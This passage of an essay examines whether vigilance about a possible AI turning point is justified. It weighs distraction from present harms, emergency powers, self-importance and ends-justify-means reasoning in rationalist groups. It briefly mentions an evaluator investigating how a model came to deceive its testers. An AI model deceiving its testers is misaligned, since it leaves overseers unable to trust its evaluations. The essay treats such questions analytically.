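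The delay therefore gains the rest of the world very little time. But Anthropic's main purpose was to improve its own precautions, and the two or three days don't measure that. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. In six weeks, a hundred people do about as much work as one person does in 12 years. If they close a gap through which someone could have stolen the model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it doesn't postpone any dangerous capability.

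The delay has a better claim to be vigilance than a promise does, because Anthropic compared its precautions with a standard, found them inadequate and gave up time in a close race. Anthropic also set a condition for ending the delay. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic will judge its own progress, but the METR team could check whether the improvements are real. If the evaluators found that the weights were still easy to steal and Anthropic began training anyway, the delay would only have looked like vigilance.

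## Does watching for a turning point harm people who need help now?

Anthropic is moving more than 100 people to work on dangers its next models may pose. Meanwhile, police have accused innocent people of crimes because face-recognition software misidentified them. One objection to vigilance is that it draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms. Another is that talk of an exceptional time gives power to the governments and companies that claim to be dealing with it.

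### The charge of distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, objected along with three of her co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic text and images were spreading widely, and a few people were gaining more power. The four wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed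 campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell, as calling it "a privilege" to ignore active harms.

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, attributes the neglect to comparing how many people live now with how many could live later. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation with Gebru published by Truthdig, Torres set the 1.3 billion people living in poverty against an estimated 10⁵⁸ possible future people. If only the numbers matter, the 1.3 billion hardly count. Gebru described a Kenyan worker who had filtered ChatGPT's output and said he lost his family because of five months of that work. She said that, on the cosmic view, such harms are "just blips on the way to utopia".

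This is a serious objection to any case for vigilance that relies on very large future populations. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present and future risks could in theory inform each other. But they think this stops happening once someone multiplies a small probability by countless future generations, because no present harm can outweigh the result. The civil servant's calculation avoids this problem because it included only people now living in her country.

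The objection is also a claim about cause and effect. In September 2026 a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic warned on television that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied that AI poses many real risks but that constant attention to the end of the world has made the situation worse. Researchers can partly test whether it has.

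### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

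The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

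If the headlines had distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the results need adjusting. After adjustment, both figures for existential harm and the rise of 0.18 remained significant.

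The drop of 0.42 is the one result that fits the objection. It is less than 5% of the scale and was just short of statistical significance after adjustment (P = 0.051). It did not recur in the June experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. So there is no consistent evidence that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. Participants also still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

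But although people can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, a minister can't spend the same $10 million on both. The participants were also online volunteers who read five headlines once, not legislators or heads of foundations who had heard the same warnings for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in funding or regulation.

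### Budgets and laws

There is less evidence about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks at what politicians did after warnings of extinction became common in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. If the warnings had distracted politicians from present harms, one would expect the reverse.

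One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru criticised. The examples are also few and all American. They show that politicians paid attention to present harms, but they don't show that anyone was better protected. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Funding for work on present harms also continued, at least at first. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021. In August 2023, a few months after the burst of publicity about extinction, it gave another $1.1 million over two years, though nobody knows what it would have given without that publicity.

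Warnings of extinction may be too weak to distract the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, argue that such warnings have not kept people mobilised, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. Someone who wants the public to be vigilant may therefore do better to start with the harms that Gebru lists.

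### Who may declare an emergency?

Even if vigilance is only a mild distraction, it could still be dangerous if believing that the times are exceptional makes people willing to give up ordinary checks on power. Harvard professor Elaine Scarry examines this danger in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), arguing that governments often claim events are moving too fast for normal deliberation. Hadfield (2011), in a review of the book, quotes her description of the assumption hidden in this claim, that "either one can think or one can act".

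In an extract that Amnesty International USA published, Scarry describes India after Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended fundamental rights in June 1975. The authorities cut off electricity to opposition newspapers and detained thousands of people without charge. In a hill town 2,000 kilometres from Delhi, children could no longer walk to school in pairs, because that counted as an assembly.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, a prominent thinker of the Third Reich, wrote of emergencies, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception" (quoted in Current Affairs' *The Politics of Emergencies*, 2020). If he was right, someone who persuades a country that it is living through the most important years in history gains a good deal of power. A president could say that a rival state is months from building superintelligence, so there is no time for safety tests, a vote or press criticism.

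Scarry answers that people can do much of their thinking beforehand. She told David Johnson in a *Boston Review* interview that a surgeon in a crisis may have to invent one thing on the spot but has already rehearsed the other nine. She also pointed to the Kobe earthquake of 1995. Japan's 300,000 neighbourhood associations had never practised for an earthquake, but they had swept their streets and looked after elderly neighbours, and this sense of responsibility carried over to clearing rubble. Scarry would therefore prepare for emergencies by spreading the ability to act among many people. Switzerland requires its citizens to build fallout shelters or pay for places in public ones, whereas the United States built shelters for its president and Congress.

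The civil servant can apply this to AI. Suppose her bill lets a minister halt the training of a dangerous model. It could specify what evidence the minister needs, require an independent evaluator to confirm it, and end the halt after 30 days unless parliament votes to extend it. The minister could then act within hours, because parliament would have held most of the debate a year earlier.

Prepared procedures can still fail. Gandhi's government used emergency powers that were already in India's constitution, and Scarry herself complains that American presidents have gone to war without the congressional declaration their constitution requires. After Gandhi lost office, India's parliament changed the rules so that "internal disturbance" was no longer a sufficient reason for an emergency, and parliament had to approve any emergency within a month and renew it every six months. A power to act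 quickly is much safer if it can be used only in narrow circumstances and expires early, and it is easier to insist on both limits before anyone is frightened.

Vigilance is closer to Scarry's preparation than to Gandhi's decree. But a vigilant public could be easier to panic into hasty action if it has learned to expect a decisive moment and has not agreed on who may declare one.

### Who profits from a special time?

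Companies can also justify what they do by claiming that this is an exceptional time. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's, "the argument to end all other arguments". A company that says AGI will solve climate change, for example, can justify using almost any amount of electricity for its data centres. Governments have paid for such promises before. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared Japan would dominate AI, and the initiative failed even by its own standards.

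Warnings about a technology can help sell it, just as promises can. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that a technology powerful enough to kill everyone also looks worth an enormous investment. deBoer suspects that the hype may be "literally about stock prices", and regrets that it makes slower progress, such as better treatment for cystic fibrosis, seem dull. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to discuss, because the company keeps its profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. Discussing how the company treats its workers, by contrast, could cost it money next year.

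AI Now's 2025 report also said that talk of AGI hid the "shallowness" of existing models. That criticism has held up poorly, but the report's question about who benefits is still relevant. A company that gains from a claim might make it whether or not it was true, so its word alone is poor evidence. The claim may still be true, just as a flood warning may be accurate even if it comes from a firm that sells flood barriers.

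Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the warnings caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, since frightened voters tend to demand regulation. Both sides may be partly right, because a company can impress investors with the power of its technology while lobbying against any particular law. A company that follows its warning with a request for inspectors with access to its models is therefore more reassuring than one that asks for subsidies and fewer rules.

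### Measures that serve both groups

Defenders of vigilance reply that concern for people now and concern for people in the future often support the same policies. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* states this as a general rule. The disclosure that Gebru and colleagues want would help an artist find out whether a company had used her work and help an evaluator investigate how a model came to deceive its testers. If the nurse's hospital has to report every wrong dose its software recommends, patients benefit now and regulators learn how to run a reporting system before they need it for something worse.

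Present harms can also make later disasters more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI already in use may worsen other existential risks through its social and political effects. Müller and Spielkamp sketch one such path, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against a common threat. They think longtermists neglect this path because it is harder to model than an AI system with the wrong goals. Vigilant people therefore have good reason to watch for these indirect risks too.

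Defenders can add that ignoring a real transition would also hurt poor people. Suppose AI replaced most call-centre work within three years. A programmer in California who also lost work to AI might live on savings while looking for another career, but a call-centre worker in Manila might have no savings, and her government would have less money to help her. She would have at least as much reason as the programmer to want someone to see the change coming.

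But she may not want the same people to decide what counts as a danger. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risk deserves some attention but objects to ranking it first, and asks whose livelihood is at stake in such fears. It points to misinformation in Kenya, which was already a serious problem before large language models. A watch list written entirely in San Francisco could easily omit that problem.

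### Where the conflict remains

Some choices require a trade-off between helping people now and preventing a future catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias and abuse from training data may do a lot to reduce present harms but little to prevent extinction. A regulator with ten inspectors has to decide how many will check welfare software and how many will visit AI companies.

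For donors the conflict is starker, and the rival cause often has nothing to do with AI. According to Müller and Spielkamp, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. If $5,000 spent on bednets prevents one death, that money could have prevented about 67,000 deaths. Since a 1% risk of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, the research would do as much good if it cut that risk by about one part in 1,200, which may well be achievable. But researchers can count deaths from malaria, while nobody can measure how far a grant has lowered the risk of extinction, and it isn't short-sighted for a donor to choose bednets for that reason.

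The nurse's four hours a year probably come out of her free time, so they don't raise this problem. Governments can also reduce the conflict by charging AI companies for inspections instead of taking the money from the welfare budget. Gebru and colleagues already want the companies to be responsible for making their products safe.

A donor may choose between two good causes, but a company has a specific obligation to people it has harmed. Müller and Spielkamp object to treating basic rights as one more quantity to weigh against future benefits, and in this case they are right. A company that has injured the workers who filter its models' output owes them treatment and compensation, and it can't spend that money on safety research instead.

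## Is belief in a special time a form of self-importance?

Companies can profit from the belief that the times are exceptional, but ordinary believers may benefit from it too. The civil servant's successors would soon replace the bills she drafts in an ordinary century, but in a pivotal one, a clause she wrote might still shape people's lives after she is dead. This gives her a reason to hope that this century is pivotal, and a critic could say that her hope explains her belief better than anything she has read about AI.

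### The argument from motive

The critic is making what philosophers call a debunking argument, which tries to weaken a belief by showing that it comes from something unconnected with its truth. A father who watches his daughter in a school play may think she was the best actor on the stage. He would probably have thought so however well she acted, so his opinion tells the other parents very little. Applied to turning points, the argument runs:

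1. People want their own lives to matter.
2. A life seems to matter more if it falls at a turning point, so people want to be living at one.
3. This desire would lead many people to believe they were living at a turning point whether or not they were.
4. Therefore, the belief deserves less trust than they give it.

When deBoer proposed his temporal Copernican principle, he listed people who he thought routinely broke it, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Yudkowsky and Alexander. He wanted them to ask how much of their view of the future came from "a deep-seated need to believe that their times are important", which he thought came from believing, or wanting to believe, that they were important themselves. His follow-up essay described a slightly different desire, for an event that would split people's lives into a before and an after and free them from laundry and waiting for the bus. He thought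 many people had this desire, and that AI gave otherwise rational people an excuse to expect such an event.

He also mentioned a cause unrelated to vanity. People experience the world from inside their own minds, so their own time seems important to them, just as they themselves do. This is harder to escape than vanity, because a modest person can resist the wish to be important but can still only look at history from the present.

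Karnofsky had already raised the charge against himself in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021). He guessed that his readers were thinking the chance of living in such a significant time was tiny, and that he was far more likely to be having "delusions of grandeur". He added in a footnote that this kind of thought had kept him sceptical for many years. MacAskill's fishiness argument also compares the small chance of living in such a time with the larger chance of being mistaken about it. The debunking argument also names a cause of the mistake, so its defenders have to show that the cause is real.

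### Vanity, convenience or habit

Critics have complained about this belief for decades, but they have blamed it on different things. The sociologist Jib Fowles coined the word "chronocentrism" in the journal *Futures* in February 1974, for the belief that one's own times are paramount and that other periods pale beside them. His definition describes a mistake about history and doesn't mention self-importance. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Chronocentrism*, Tom Standage called it a form of egotism in *The Victorian Internet* (1998), his history of the telegraph, in which he wrote that people think their own generation is "poised on the very cusp of history".

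The telegraph supports Standage's point less well than it seems to, because its enthusiasts were exaggerating a real change. When engineers laid the first Atlantic cable in 1858, enthusiasts announced that it would end war. They were badly wrong about that, but they were right that messages would soon cross the ocean faster than any ship, and that trade, diplomacy and newspapers would change permanently.

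In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, used the word "epochalism" for the mistaken belief that one lives in truly exceptional times. He blamed it mainly on ignorance of history and on convenience. He thought pessimists were as prone to it as optimists, since their warnings only matter if what they warn about is unprecedented. One of his targets, Andrew Keen, had called social media the most wrenching cultural change since the Industrial Revolution, with hardly any evidence. Morozov also noticed that people argue in a circle, treating the internet as revolutionary because of some new feature and the feature as revolutionary because it belongs to the internet. Someone could argue the same way about AI, claiming that this century must be decisive because AI is arriving, and that AI must be decisive because this century is so unusual.

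The blogger HKO, who reproduces Morozov's passage, suggests that new technology may only be another step in the progression from the pen to the printing press, the word processor and the text message. This comparison is reasonable for a device that carries people's words faster, but it fits less well with a system that can write the message or do the research the message is about.

The literary critic Frank Kermode gave an explanation that applies to everybody in *The Sense of an Ending* (1967, reissued 2000), part of which had appeared in *Partisan Review* as *The New Apocalyptists* (1966). People are always in the middle of history, and they make sense of the middle of a story by imagining how it ends. Kermode therefore thought that anyone who thinks about the future tends to assume that their own time has some extraordinary relation to it. Even Pitirim Sorokin, who wrote a book about how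 earlier thinkers had responded to ages of crisis, took it for granted that the 20th century was having the greatest crisis of all.

The calendar encourages people to believe that an age is ending. Nietzsche died in 1900 and Max Planck published his quantum hypothesis in the last weeks of that year, so it is easy to think that an age really did end with the century. Others prefer 1914, and Kermode remarked that people can justify any date by some calculation. The poet W. B. Yeats expected an age to end in 1927, but no apocalypse came that year.

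Kermode's most troubling remark for a believer is "If the evidence looks good to us, so it did to them." People in earlier centuries saw armies in the sky and expected the Antichrist. Kermode thought it childish to claim that nuclear bombs give us more authentic feelings of crisis than those visions gave them. He may well be right about the feelings, but a nuclear bomb, unlike an army in the sky, can destroy a city whatever anyone feels about it. Kermode didn't deny this sort of difference. He agreed that technology was changing faster than ever before and wrote that there was "nothing fictive about that", but he distrusted the plot that people built around the change.

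He also wrote that crisis is "a way of thinking about one's moment" and not a property of the moment. That is plausible if a crisis is a mood, but a period can be pivotal without anyone feeling that it is, as the early years of CFC use were.

In a 1983 interview with Gérard Raulet, reprinted in *Politics, Philosophy, Culture*, Michel Foucault criticized his own profession for treating the present as a moment of rupture, completion or returning dawn. He called this one of the most harmful habits in modern thought and admitted to it himself. His book *The Order of Things* (1966) had ended by suggesting that "man", as modern thought understood him, might soon vanish like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea.

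Foucault thought philosophers should still study the present closely, because it was very interesting, but should have the modesty to accept that their time was not the point at which everything ends and begins again. He first called it "a time like any other" and then corrected himself, saying it was "never quite like any other". He wanted them to find where existing arrangements were fragile and could change. History helps because it shows that people made those arrangements, often by accident, and can unmake them if they know how they were made. The civil servant could read her bill this way without ranking her century against others, by looking for the clause that everyone treats as inevitable and finding out who put it there.

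### Was Li Si wrong?

Li Si's motives are unusually well recorded. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century after Li Si's death, Li Si was a minor clerk when he noticed that the rats in a latrine ate filth and ran from people and dogs, while the rats in a granary grew fat undisturbed. He decided that a man's success, like a rat's, depends on where he places himself, and he left for Qin, the strongest of the Chinese states. There he told its ruler that this was the one moment in ten thousand ages.

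Anyone trying to debunk this at the time could easily have pointed out that an ambitious newcomer applying for a job was telling a powerful man that his reign was the most important time there had ever been.

But Li Si's speech, as Sima Qian reports it, contained several claims. He said, correctly, that Qin was strong enough to sweep its rivals away like dust from a stove. He also said that if Qin delayed, the other states would recover, form an alliance and become impossible to conquer. We can't test this claim, but the worry was sensible, because alliances had driven Qin back before. His boast about ten thousand ages was far grander. The word he used for "age" can mean a generation of 30 years, so if we take him literally, he was comparing his moment with 300,000 years of history, about as long as our species has existed.

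A rival had Li Si put to death in 208 BC, and the dynasty collapsed two years later. Yet the model of a single empire run by appointed officials, which Li Si had helped to build, shaped Chinese government for about two thousand years, as did the common script he helped to standardise. Li Si was vain and he exaggerated, but he was right that the period was pivotal, which was what mattered for the decision. That did not make him a good guide to using the opportunity. In 213 BC he persuaded the emperor to burn most privately owned works of history and philosophy.

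A critic can reply that we remember Li Si because Qin won. Many other ministers must have told their kings that the moment had come, and most of those kings lost. This is a fair point about how much to trust an adviser's word. If only five in 100 such speeches were correct, someone who knew nothing else should have given Li Si a 5% chance of being right. They should then have counted Qin's soldiers and its rivals' soldiers, because neither number depended on Li Si's ambition.

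### How common is the belief?

If most people in every generation think they live at a turning point, one person's belief that she does is weak evidence that she is right. The best-known figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of about 10,000 American adults in April 2022, in which 39% said that humanity was living in the end times, including 63% of evangelical Protestants. Only one in ten respondents thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return during their lifetime, so many who said yes to the first question apparently did not expect anything to happen soon.

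The survey measured a mixture of religious doctrine and general gloom, not self-importance. Someone who thinks God will end the world may conclude that her own actions hardly affect it. The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues have since separated some of these beliefs in surveys of Americans and Canadians. They found that roughly a third of Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime. They also asked whether humans or a god would cause the end, whether it would be good or bad, and how much control people felt they had over it. A critic who wants to show that believers are self-important needs the answer to the question about control.

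Still, the figures limit how much the belief alone can prove. Suppose 39% of people would say they were living in decisive times even in an ordinary year. Even if everyone said so in a decisive year, a given person would be only about 2.6 times as likely to say it then as in an ordinary year. Hearing one person say it would therefore raise a 10% probability that the year is decisive to at most about 22%.

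Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied something that sounds similar in "The End of History Illusion" (2013). They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. People of every age predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In one experiment, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago now.

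In a way, this illusion shows that people overrate the present, as writers sometimes claim, because the participants seemed to think their characters had only just finished developing. But they expected too little future change, and they were judging themselves, not world history. If the same illusion affects how people think about society, it would make them assume that life in 2050 will be much like life now, and so bias them against believing in transformative technology.

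None of these studies tested whether the wish to matter makes people believe in turning points. To find out, researchers could make some participants feel insignificant and others feel important, then ask both groups how much this century will matter to later ones. Until someone does this well, the third step of the debunking argument remains a plausible guess.

### What a biased opinion is worth

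A suspect motive doesn't make a claim false. One reader told deBoer that his argument was like reassuring an airline passenger that only about one flight in ten million ends in the loss of the aircraft, when a wing has just come off. The reader thought nuclear weapons were the missing wing. A passenger who raises the alarm may have expected disaster on every flight for years, and may even enjoy being right, but the other passengers should still look out of the window to check.

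People also have motives for dismissing the idea. The same reader wondered whether deBoer had an "internal urge" to see the present as one more stretch of undistinguished history. A reader of his follow-up essay suggested that it is comforting to think the future will resemble the present, because then we won't miss much by dying. DeBoer himself thinks it is human nature to make the extraordinary seem mundane, which is why people can feel underwhelmed by a new games console despite its remarkable engineering. He meant this as a reason to seek happiness in ordinary life, but it is also a reason to expect that people would get used to a real transformation while it was happening, which would make it harder to notice.

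We can't assume that these biases cancel out, because nobody knows how strong they are and they affect different people. Someone who has built a career on AI risk is probably more biased toward belief than a dentist is. A person can estimate her own bias and reduce her confidence to match.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the civil servant gives her century a 10% chance of being pivotal and then reads the case that it is. If she had no stake in the answer, she would have an 80% chance of finding the case convincing if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false, so finding it convincing should raise her estimate to about 31%. Now suppose that her wish to matter doubles her chance of finding a false case convincing, to 40%. Her bias makes her being convinced weaker evidence, but it should still raise her estimate from 10% to about 18%.

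A colleague of hers hopes to retire in a world like the one he grew up in. The case would convince him only 20% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. If it doesn't convince him, a neutral observer's estimate should fall only from 10% to about 8.6%, since it probably wouldn't have convinced him either way. If it does convince him, the estimate should rise to 31%, as much as if it had convinced an unbiased reader.

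The most informative opinions therefore come from people who change their minds against their inclinations. Karnofsky is arguably one of them. He had spent years looking for charities with strong evidence behind them, and he wrote on Cold Takes that his conclusion was "very far from where I expected to end up". But he also credited many of his ideas to years of discussion in the effective altruism and rationalist communities, where a number of people already took the conclusion seriously, and wanting to agree with friends could also be a motive. MacAskill's change of view may be better evidence, because he had published a careful argument for the opposite side and had something to lose by softening it.

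Karnofsky answered the charge of grandeur directly, arguing that no modest view of our place in history is available. In his view, our place would look ordinary if the galaxy were full of settled planets and history books showed that we had arrived late, or if nobody had any hope of building computers or spacecraft. Instead, space travel looks possible and the galaxy looks empty. He thought it more likely than not that humanity would never fill the galaxy, but he argued that being nearly certain of this would require surprising confidence about technology, extinction or aliens.

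He also said he would move a long way from his view if astronomers began finding signs of intelligent life elsewhere, because whatever had stopped other species from spreading would probably stop us. People who believe something only because they want to seldom say so specifically what would change their minds. His answer is less convincing against deBoer, who thinks the distances between stars rule out settling them and doesn't find that view strange.

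### The time, the group and the self

After scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, many Americans stopped buying spray cans. A shopper who did so had to believe that something important was happening to the atmosphere, but not that she was important herself or that people who worried about ozone were a special group on whom the future depended. She could have thought of herself as one of millions of people making the same choice.

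The claims "this time matters", "my group matters" and "I matter" are easy to confuse because they often occur together. An AI researcher may think that the next decade will be decisive, that a few hundred people in San Francisco will decide it, and that she is one of the ten who really understand the problem. The wish to be important explains her belief about the ten well, but it explains her belief about the decade less well, because whether the decade is decisive doesn't depend on her career.

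The duty to be vigilant requires only the claim about the time and some small chance that attention will help. A defender of the debunking argument might say that believing in this chance is itself self-important, since someone who thinks her reading will change nothing has no reason to read. But the chance can be very small. The voter in the earlier example had one chance in 400 million of making a difference, and spending an evening on the subject would not make her self-important.

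Living at a turning point does little to set a person apart, because about eight billion other people are living at it too. Karnofsky's claim was about everyone alive this century, and he reacted to it by feeling underqualified. Sagan also saw no conflict between human smallness and a decisive time. Karnofsky quotes the passage in which Ann Druyan and Sagan look at a photograph of the Earth as a tiny dot and mock "our imagined self-importance". It comes from *Pale Blue Dot*, the same book in which Sagan described the time of perils.

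The greater temptation is to feel important for having noticed that the time is special. In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines people in the distant future looking back at our century from a galaxy full of life. They see that everything they love once depended on a single fragile planet, and that most of its roughly ten billion inhabitants barely noticed. They also see a few longtermists who did notice and are looking forward to meet their gaze.

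The scene is moving, and it offers the reader a place in a small group that an entire galaxy will admire, which is almost exactly what deBoer says believers want. Carlsmith knew the scene proved nothing. He called it a mixture of thought experiment and fantasy, and warned that the whole picture might be wrong. He also imagined the same descendants noticing which parts of the longtermists' work had been a social game or had served their own interests, how much effort had gone into preventing disasters that were never going to happen, and what they had left undone in the meantime. In a worse future, their hopes would look naive, or nobody would be there to look back.

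Carlsmith compared the feeling with reading Seneca, who wrote almost 2,000 years ago that a whole lifetime would not be enough to study the sky, and that later ages would discover things hidden from his own. Seneca was right about his place in history, and he reached that view by considering how little his generation knew, without claiming that it was especially important.

The civil servant can try a version of this on herself by imagining that a colleague in another department has already found and fixed the dangerous clause, and that nobody will ever hear about the evenings she spent reading. She cares about the clause if she feels relieved. If she is disappointed, she should re-examine how she came to believe that it mattered so much, and then still check the clause.

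## Does vigilance distort judgement and conduct?

The civil servant may care about the clause for its own sake, and be right that it matters, and still behave worse because of what she believes. She might decide that securing a good law justifies a lie, or stop listening to anyone who doesn't share her worry. She might work so hard that she never asks whether the work is helping, or become too frightened or tired to notice the thing she was watching for.

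The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Essays and interviews are the main sources on the lie and the closed circle, while psychologists have run experiments on fatigue in people keeping watch since the 1940s.

### When the stakes seem to excuse anything

Suppose the civil servant accepts the estimate that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years, which is an expected loss of 80 million lives. If putting a false figure in a briefing would cut that risk by one part in a million, it would save 80 lives in expectation, and hardly anyone thinks a false figure is worse than 80 deaths. The same reasoning would justify leaking a colleague's medical records or threatening a minister.

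Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the website Idle Words, attacked this kind of arithmetic in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb. He said communist rulers had made the same argument when they promised that everyday life would improve once the party had fixed the world. He thought it now helped rich men in Silicon Valley ignore the poverty around them and imagine they were Batman. He said some believers reasoned that clever people should take over the world before a superintelligent machine did.

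The talk is a comic polemic based mainly on Cegłowski's impressions of his own industry, and some of its technical claims are now outdated. He saw no way to keep improving AI systems except by adding data, whereas AI now does a growing share of the research that improves AI. But his question, "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?", is fair even if the belief is true.

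For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people with links to troubled groups in or near the rationalist community, a movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better and to which Brennan belongs. Several of them named consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, as one of the riskier ideas to take seriously. In one group, a camp at the Burning Man festival, the leader persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. It followed that no amount of their time or money was too much to spend on curing him. His promises were less plausible than the civil servant's fears, but both led to sacrifice by the same reasoning.

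A worried, well-meaning person who rarely misjudges a situation can still be mistaken most of the times she concludes that a serious wrong is justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wrong is justified in one out of every 1,000 situations where someone considers it. If she recognises that case but also misjudges one in 100 of the others, she will conclude about 11 times that the wrong is justified, and about ten of those conclusions will be mistaken.

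She could reply that the one good exception might save the world and so make up for ten mistakes, but if the stakes are that high, her mistakes may be enormous too. For example, a civil servant who falsifies the evidence for a pivotal law could entrench a bad law for centuries.

Brennan therefore suggests that people adopt "ethical injunctions", things they won't do even when they have a very good argument for doing them. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, makes a related case in *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025). She argues that if campaigners let the goal of preventing extinction override their concern about tyranny, they would make tyranny more likely and lose allies who hate it. They would also give cover to people who wanted power for other reasons, and might stop valuing freedom even where it barely conflicted with their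 goal.

Salamon prefers exceptions agreed in advance to a single rule that always takes priority. In Judaism, for example, people should break the Sabbath if doing so might save a life. Everyone knows this exception beforehand, so nobody has to invent it in a panic. The civil servant could similarly decide that the stakes entitle her to cancel a holiday, annoy her superiors or use the legal protections for whistleblowers, but never to falsify evidence.

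Neither Brennan nor Salamon tests whether people who adopt such limits do less harm. Still, the argument for the limits, which is based on human error, is a good one, and an honest person gives up very little by adopting them.

### The few who can see

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that "perhaps a few hundred people" understood what was about to happen, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies. He counted himself among them, but added that it remained to be seen whether they were right about the next few years. He said they might turn out to be an odd footnote in history, or be remembered alongside the physicists who built the atomic bomb.

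Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 has held up well. But the belief that only a few people can see what is coming can still do harm. If an economist objects to a step in his argument, someone who counts himself among those few can take her objection as a sign that she doesn't understand. As members of the group become surer of this belief, fewer people can correct them.

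People who see a danger can also easily assume they have the right to decide what to do about it. A doctor who spots an epidemic first should warn people, but she doesn't have the right to close the schools herself.

Brennan describes an extreme case of this at Leverage Research, an organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers lived together and mostly socialised and dated within the group. The organisation arranged their meals and transport and handled their post. Research teams kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier teams couldn't act as a check on the others. Brennan writes that researchers felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived. Some came to believe in demons, at first as a metaphor for thoughts that pass between people, and then more literally.

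The Burning Man camp leader controlled disagreement more deliberately. If a follower objected to something he had done, he asked several others what they thought. If three said he was wrong and one agreed with him, he would send the one who agreed to talk to the objector.

Believing that the future is at stake didn't always have these effects. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early shared home for young rationalists. He would get himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the observable universe depended on his learning to program. He learned, and now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. Brennan thinks groups like his did well because they worked on things in the outside world, where people can tell whether they have succeeded. The troubled groups spent their time on tense conversations about each other's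 minds, sometimes for ten hours at a stretch. Even within Leverage, a team developing a cryptocurrency stayed relatively healthy.

The interviews are good evidence that some people were harmed in this way, and that most of those who spoke to Brennan blamed the group's beliefs as well as pressure from its leaders. They can't show how common such groups are or whether belief in a pivotal time causes them. Brennan spoke to only ten insiders, including friends and former partners, who were explaining events in hindsight. One of them suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just "more interestingly dysfunctional". The proposed difference between inward-looking and outward-looking groups is plausible, but nobody in the article tests it.

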